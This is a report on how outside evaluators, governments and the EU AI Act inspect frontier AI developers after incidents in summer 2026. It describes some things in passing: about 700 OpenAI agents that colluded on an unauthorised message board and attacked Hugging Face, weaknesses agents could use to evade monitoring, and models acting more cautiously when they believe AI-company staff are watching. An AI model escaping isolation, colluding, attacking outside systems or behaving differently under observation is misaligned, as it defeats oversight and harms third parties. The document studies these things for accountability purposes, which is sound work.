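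These incidents show that inspecting AI can be dangerous. To find out the most a model can do, testers may deliberately lower its safeguards, as OpenAI says some cyber evaluations do, and a mistake in the setup can then harm people who have nothing to do with the test. By contrast, a contractor who measures the wall of a tank with ultrasound does not put the neighbours at risk.

The incidents also changed what outside evaluators asked for. Until recently they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. An evaluator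 with access only to the model can't examine these procedures. British railway inspectors had a similar difficulty when they inspected the finished Tay Bridge.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the attack. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may misbehave. No public authority appointed them, and they had no legal power to demand records or testimony. OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports on 26 August.

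METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

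The investigators had little time to examine all this. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If all three had read for eight hours on each of those days, they would have had to get through about eight messages and files a minute to finish. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

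One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the AI agents' analysis often missed key details and was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. He also said that researchers lacked good ways to work out what many agents are doing together. The message count is probably reliable, since ordinary software can count messages. The conclusion about motive is less certain because it depends on interpreting what the agents wrote.

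Some people also questioned the investigators' independence. Curi reports that one of the leading investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the inquiry ended, and it says it takes no funding from frontier developers. The connection is weaker than Yolland's conflict of interest at the Tay Bridge inquiry, but a public authority would normally have chosen investigators without such a tie.

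From 21 July to 11 August, in a separate review, one researcher each from METR and Redwood examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story, reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on devices that never left the building.

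METR and Redwood had enough access to find several weaknesses that agents could have used to avoid monitoring or restrictions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the reviewers had agreed not to disclose what it removed. OpenAI said that it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it had in use, but nobody outside the company, including METR and Redwood, had verified this.

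### The September promises

In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay promising to embed outside evaluators in the company. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), he said they would have desks, badges and access to Anthropic's training and safety procedures. They could publish their main findings about risks and incidents, and say what access they had or had not received, without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

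OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that his company would do this too, and spoke of "employee-like access". Elon Musk, who controls xAI, also supported the idea. Ough suggests the developers may keep these promises because embedded evaluators could make lawmakers less likely to intervene. He also notes that OpenAI announced a safety unit called Superalignment in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

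On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

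The Accord asks for less than the chief executives had promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could do that while giving them narrow access, whereas an evaluator with an employee's access could follow a problem from one team to another. OpenAI linked its arrangements to the Accord when it presented them in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

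### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. OpenAI says they receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of its training) and conversations with staff. The agreements differ a good deal in what each assessor may see and publish.

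Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the company's control over them or over later models. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI has agreed to provide selected models, including unreleased ones, along with checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, and behaviour that its monitors have flagged.

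Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what it can conclude. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Those grounds could cover much of what an assessor might want, so the value of the agreement will depend on how often OpenAI uses them.

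METR's main task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks. It can sample checkpoints from that run, the model's attempts at tasks, and the records of OpenAI's monitors. METR sets its own priorities within limits agreed with OpenAI. The companies have also reached a preliminary agreement on another review of the monitoring system. METR can look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed, which is more useful than checking their results, but it can do this only in this one run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. METR had said assessors should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

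Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the most detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, due to start in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Transluce's staff will be able to use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read their raw chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before answering. They will also see selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

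Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if one of them behaves worse than any released model. Those results will go, with the rest of its unredacted findings, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may act on them, but the public would have no way to tell whether it had. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

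Goodfire's work looks more like consultancy than inspection. The firm specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help to find and correct faults, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire may make the models safer, but it is poorly placed to give an independent judgement of models it has helped to repair.

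Even an assessor with good access may not see how a model normally behaves. In August, Transluce reported that models change their behaviour depending on whom they think they are talking to. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes the experiment, which kept the tasks the same and varied only whom the model was told it was helping. The average effects were small, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought they were helping an employee of an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their reasoning. Newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, so the change is harder to spot. This makes Apollo's question about detectable reasoning especially important.

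### Payment and the next invitation

Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and office space. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies, that it had paid some outside consultants but had not made payment depend on their findings. METR and Apollo had also tested its o3 model. Assessors who take no fee avoid one of the incentives that corrupted the audits in Gujarat.

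Outside assessors still depend on the developer for access. Transluce hopes to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but has not settled the details with OpenAI. An assessor that embarrasses a developer might not be invited back, and a small organisation that specialises in frontier models has few other developers to approach. Publishing refusals and redactions helps, because a developer that drops a critical assessor may have to explain why. Assigning assessors by lottery, as in Gujarat, would address the problem more directly.

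### Who may talk to the assessors

The strongest criticism of OpenAI's agreements is about assessors' access to its staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read internal Slack messages. Employees help an outsider find blind spots, she told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio).

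Under Apollo's terms, for example, OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches an assessor, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an employee says that a manager ignored an alarm, OpenAI refuses to confirm this, and Apollo finds no record of it. Apollo cannot publish what the employee said. It can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

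OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Requiring such confirmation can stop a rumour from being published as a finding. Reuters reports that developers also worry evaluators might take secrets to a competitor.

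This reply explains why OpenAI wants some control, but not why it needs to know who has approached an assessor. The coal-mine safety directors who confided in inspectors would probably have said less if head office had to join the conversation. Boeing required members of its delegated unit to report their technical discussions with the FAA, which carried the same risk. OpenAI could keep its rule about publication and still let employees speak to assessors in confidence.

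Employees may have another reason for caution. OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety, and they later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz largely agrees that OpenAI has fallen short of the pledge, but he welcomes the agreements because the assessors are credible and the company admitted them voluntarily.

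### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic has come closer to what the two chief executives promised. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

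METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access. The biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, at the lowest level, conducts narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and may publish without permission. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face, one of the few candidates with direct experience of an attack by AI agents.

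METR published its first report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. It examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its most general conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In October, Anthropic had described the grounds for redaction as limited to such matters as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. According to METR, however, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report.

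Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a commercial reason, but it's also a plausible safety reason if rapid progress is itself a danger. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts who might interpret it differently can't see it to check METR's judgement. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is more than it was allowed to disclose after the summer review at OpenAI.

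The team's small size is another limit. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep examiners permanently at the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow long-established methods. Six people who must read everything Anthropic's staff produce and also design their own tests will inevitably leave something unread. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors need access to people above all.

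But he warns that auditors who share an office and go out for drinks with the staff find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Grabosky and Braithwaite's study of Australian agencies supports this concern. Bank regulators rotate their examiners for much the same reason. METR would find rotation difficult because few people have the skills and many of them already know one another. For example, an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR.

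### The US government's testing centre

An official inspector could examine secret evidence and act on it without publishing it, which would avoid part of the problem with redactions. The US government already has a small body that tests AI models, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It relies on cooperation from developers. OpenAI was among the first to sign a voluntary agreement with it, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

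The centre receives $10 million a year and has no permanent leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports these details and adds that the centre has stopped publishing its research. In August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its findings on the safety of particular AI systems. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

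Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, since an agency can gain resources and lose independence at the same time. If the centre published its test results, outsiders could at least look for signs of interference.

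The White House has so far preferred to let the industry police itself. One official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and can slow down their own models if they think the situation is dire. Some White House officials also think the existing private evaluators are too close to the companies. That is a reason to strengthen a public body, which the government has not done. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asks what role is left for government testing if the largest developers hire their own evaluators.

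A larger centre would still need better methods. Sayash Kapoor, who has studied how to evaluate agents, says there is no standard way to test how safely they act in the real world. Earlier tests checked only the final result, such as whether the agent had booked the right flight. A tester has to examine every step, because an agent can make a serious mistake and still reach the right answer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face generated far more steps than a few people could read.

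### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the centre's, although Britain has far fewer frontier developers to examine. It tested OpenAI's o3 before release, as did its American counterpart, and was still testing the company's models in the summer of 2026. One of its tests was among those in which models went beyond their limits, so even a well-funded official body can run an unsafe test.

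The institute's larger budget lets it hire specialists and run more tests, but it too depends on developers' goodwill, because no British law gives it a right to inspect their models or records. A developer can decide which models to hand over and when. If the institute finds a serious fault, it can warn the company and ministers, but it cannot withhold approval, because Britain does not require any for a new AI model.

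## European Union powers to inspect AI models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to AI models under the AI Act. Before then it needed the developer's agreement, as Britain's AI Security Institute still does. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to its model GPT-5.5 Cyber. After four or five meetings with Anthropic, the Commission still had no access to that company's Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

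The Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their products. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, its developer must also test it for weaknesses, reduce the risks, protect the model from cyberattacks and report serious incidents, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, and developers of older models have longer to comply.

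The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the developers. They don't need its approval to release a model, so the office has to discover problems and then act on them.

### From dialogue to fines

The AI Office can begin with a structured dialogue, asking a developer about topics such as internal testing and safeguards. This step is optional, and the AI Act's articles on information and access mention no fine for a developer that is unhelpful during it.

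Under *Article 91*, on the European Commission's website, the Commission can also request the documents that the Act makes developers keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they say.

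*Article 92*, also on the European Commission's website, lets the AI Office test a developer's model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office may do so if the developer's answers are not enough to judge compliance. It may also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists, and in that case it doesn't have to request information first. The developer must provide access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or by other technical means, including source code.

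Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. The Commission therefore has more options than the one FERC used at the Edenville dam, where FERC revoked the licence and lost its authority. But withdrawal could have a similar weakness, because a developer may still run a model internally after it leaves the European market. Tests inside developers caused many of the incidents of summer 2026.

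Article 101 sets the maximum fine for a developer:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 0.03 × T

where T is the developer's worldwide turnover in a year. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives both figures. They are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. A law firm's article on Mondaq says the same limit applies to a developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation. A developer that already expects the maximum fine for a breach may therefore have little more to lose by hiding it, unless the Commission fines it separately for each offence.

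Large fines deter firms only if the AI Office can find breaches. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Access to weights, code and infrastructure

The Act gives little detail on what access to a model involves. The Commission supplied that detail in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings*.

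Under this regulation, the Commission may ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine its answers) and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer gives its employees. Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while they use it. The Commission decides how much access to request for an official evaluation, whereas OpenAI decides how much its embedded assessors get.

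The Commission must specify what it wants and set a deadline. It may set minimum speeds for the connection, since a slow one could make it impractical to run thousands of tests. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This makes it harder for the developer to learn which tests its model failed and train it to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Like PIP, the developer will know that an evaluation is coming, but it may not know what the evaluators are looking for. However, logs help a developer notice when a test is going wrong, so evaluators who test a model's hacking skills without logs will need their own monitoring. According to etailment, the Commission says it is building secure test environments.

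A developer might challenge the regulation in court for going further than the Act. Article 92 names APIs and source code, but not weights or infrastructure. It also allows "further appropriate technical means and tools", a phrase that probably covers both. When the Commission consulted on a draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the broad access powers, which it regarded as a clarification of the Act.

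The regime is weaker on access to people. Articles 91 and 92 do not let the AI Office interview a developer's staff or enter its premises. According to Mondaq, the office has both powers over certain AI systems (finished products that use a model), including those built by the model's own developer. It might therefore be able to question a developer's staff about its chatbot, but not about an unreleased model.

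The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure tool through which people who work with developers can report possible breaches to the AI Office. By contrast, OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research don't let staff approach the assessors in confidence.

### Independent experts and the developer's rights

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. The developer can object that an expert is not independent or qualified, but cannot choose a replacement. This removes one of the conflicts of interest in the Gujarat audits and in the certification of PIP's implants, where firms chose who inspected them.

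In judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify an expert for having such a contract. Few organisations can test frontier models, and several of those, including METR and Apollo, have agreements with OpenAI, so strict exclusion might leave the Commission with independent experts who have little experience of the work.

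Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of no more than 50 pages, plus annexes. The developer can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other firms' secrets removed. Normally, only a few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts acting for the developer may see the unredacted file, and they must keep it from their client. The Commission must give a firm at least a week to object before disclosing anything the firm considers confidential.

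The Commission can fine a developer for conduct up to five years old. Each formal step in an investigation, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years. Court cases can extend that limit.

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before any of this, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the Act. This standard is much lower than the absolute proof that the NRC's staff demanded at Davis-Besse. But because it requires an apparent breach as well as a danger, the Commission could not order interim measures against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

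Most of these powers were already in the draft the Commission published in March 2026. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the draft covered source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* noted that it provided for interim measures. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, said the draft needed significant improvements.

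The final text gives developers at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft. The draft also required an "open and transparent" procedure for choosing experts, while the final text requires a public call for candidates. The Commission can make a standing list from these candidates and later appoint people without another selection, which should save time after an incident. The Commission must now also name the tools and the deadline in its decision requesting access. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* quotes the matching sentence of the draft, which mentions neither.

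### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. It sent requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also said in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had sent the requests that week, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The later date may come from a message she posted on LinkedIn that weekend.

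Reports disagree about how many firms the Commission questioned about copyright and how many about safety and security. Euractiv and Mondaq say more than 30 firms had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Arab48 says more than 30 answered questions about safety and security. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), an AFP story, gives the Commission's figure of more than 30 for both subjects together.

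Euractiv's account is the most reliable because it comes from an interview with Virkkunen, and it is consistent with the Commission's total. It means that most of the roughly 30 firms received questions about copyright, while a smaller number, which the Commission has not disclosed, received questions about safety. Mätzler's account supports this, since he says only developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties.

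The copyright questions went to firms that had not published the required summary of their training material or had not answered informal inquiries. Arab48 reported that Chinese companies were among those that received the requests.

The Commission sent the safety questions to only some developers of the most advanced models because it was already in close contact with the others. It asked the recipients how they secured their models and buildings to prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Although the requests followed the summer's escapes, these questions were mostly about general safeguards.

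### Simple requests and requests by decision

According to Mätzler, the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for AI systems the AI Office supervises, a firm does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, the firm must answer and can also be fined for an incomplete reply.

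Article 91 says that a developer "shall supply" the information the Commission requests about its models, and Mondaq accordingly describes these requests as legally binding. Euractiv agrees that developers have a legal duty to answer, but reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a developer for not answering.

These accounts are consistent if "simple" describes the Commission's procedure and not the developer's duty. A developer that ignored the August letter would have failed in its duty, but the Commission would probably have sent another letter before fining it. The Commission could fine a developer immediately for a false answer, so a developer that does not know the answer has reason to ask for more time instead of guessing.

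### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their first incidents before they told the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In October the Commission named both companies, having earlier declined to say whom it was questioning. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that the Commission wanted information about the attacks. It is unclear whether the Commission sent new letters that month. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* lists questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as the August requests.

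The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on Friday 6 November. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon the following week that it had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which of them had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, the Commission also asked which models were involved. The AI Office was still analysing the answers to its first requests.

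Virkkunen said the two companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, which was true of OpenAI in the days after the Hugging Face attack. Asking a developer for information can't reveal an incident the developer has missed, but the Commission can request the monitoring records, where someone else might find it.

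On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as that month. Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026) and ynet's *דיווח* (2026) repeat Bloomberg's report. Neither says that the Commission had already opened proceedings.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) both reported in October that the EU was investigating the two companies. This seems to have meant that the AI Office was gathering information, because in November Virkkunen still described formal investigations as a possible next step.

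The Commission can ask questions, test a model or order changes without opening proceedings. Opening proceedings is the first formal step towards a fine.

### Models that are still being tested

Any fine for the summer's incidents may depend on whether the Act applied to the models when they escaped. Some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market, not those a developer is still testing, according to Punto Informatico. If they are right, a developer that carelessly let an experimental model escape may not have breached the Act. The lawyers' view has a practical advantage, because developers make many experimental versions they never sell, and assessing each one as a product would be expensive.

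A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But the Act begins to apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Arab48 reports that Virkkunen has said the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If that includes testing, the official described a narrower scope for the rules than she did.

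The official's version is difficult to apply to the most important duties, which require a developer to assess and reduce risks before anything goes wrong. If the Act starts to apply only when the model escapes, the developer had no such duties while it was setting up the test. After the escape, it would have to report the incident, but Virkkunen has confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic did report incidents.

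The Commission has a better argument in Article 92, which allows the AI Office to ask a developer about a model's internal testing and internal safeguards. Legislators evidently expected the office to look at what happens inside a developer. However, the passage concerns models that the Act already covers, so it does not settle whether the Act covers an unreleased model.

The dispute would matter less if the developers were testing models that they also sold, because the Act already applied to those and the lawyers' argument would protect only experimental models. The Commission asked which models were involved, and the answer may affect the outcome more than either legal theory.

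OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when developers already had duties under the Act but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The implementing regulation allows fines for conduct up to five years old but does not specify whether that includes conduct before August 2026. Both companies had signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to reducing risks and reporting incidents, but the code is voluntary and cannot make the law apply to more models.

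### Access to training records

The dispute also affects which training records the Commission can inspect. Once a developer releases a model, the Commission can probably ask how the developer trained and tested it, even under the lawyers' reading. Article 91 covers any information the Commission needs to judge compliance, and a developer can hardly show that it assessed a model's risks without records made before the release.

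The lawyers interpret the law as giving the Commission no right to the records of a model that the developer never releases. The official's interpretation is that the Commission gets that right only after the model has escaped and affected the EU market. If the Hugging Face incident arose early in development, as Apollo Research argues, the Commission may be unable to demand the most useful records in time. METR can already see some of OpenAI's training records, but only because OpenAI agreed.

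If Virkkunen is right that the Commission's powers cover a model's whole life cycle, the Commission could ask for such records during training. It could then check work in progress, as the inspectors did at the Forth Bridge, whereas Hutchinson inspected the Tay Bridge after it was built. But a court would probably have to confirm Virkkunen's reading before a reluctant developer complied.

Even if the Commission had a clear right to see a developer's records, the developer might already have deleted them. Neither Article 91 nor the implementing regulation specifies how long developers must keep checkpoints, training logs or test transcripts. The files for a large model take up a lot of storage, so companies have an ordinary reason to delete them. If the EU required developers to keep these records for a fixed period after a model's release, the Commission could at least reconstruct how the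 model came to behave badly, whichever reading of the Act prevails.

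## Audit laws and official investigations of AI developers

The European Commission can order a developer to give official testers access to its model. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that rely mainly on developers' own reports. Illinois will also require large developers to hire an outside auditor from 2028. To learn more about OpenAI's incidents in the summer of 2026, California used a subpoena and then a lawsuit.

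### What developers must report

California acted first, in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do to prevent one. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities but must follow their frameworks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments for each new model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks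 from models they use internally.

Officials therefore read the developer's own summaries. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it gives the office no right to test a model or read the records behind a summary.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The attack on Hugging Face may not have been one. Three of the act's four definitions require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board, and lawyers could argue about whether that was deception. An AI agent could apparently break into another company's servers without its developer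 having to report it to the state.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. Both also make large developers register and pay fees towards the cost of running the scheme, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The three laws differ mainly in the following ways:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
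| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A shorter deadline helps only after the developer knows what has happened. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and no reporting period would have started before then.

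Employees may learn of a danger before auditors or investigators do. California and Illinois bar developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who tell the state attorney general about a serious danger or a breach of the law. In California, these employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

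This lets some staff approach an official without the company joining the conversation, which OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research does not. But the Illinois AI law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who sees a manager ignore an alarm would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Embedded assessors are not the developer's employees, so the AI law probably doesn't protect them either.

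### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach that a group of experts had recommended to California's governor. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published advice on carrying out that approach in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes a dilemma lawmakers face because AI changes so quickly. Early rules may lock in methods that don't work, but waiting for better evidence may expose the public to serious harm.

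Under one proposal, the state would let AI developers design their own precautions, because they have most of the technical expertise, but would require them to disclose the supporting evidence. Public bodies would then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers would use what they learn to write better rules.

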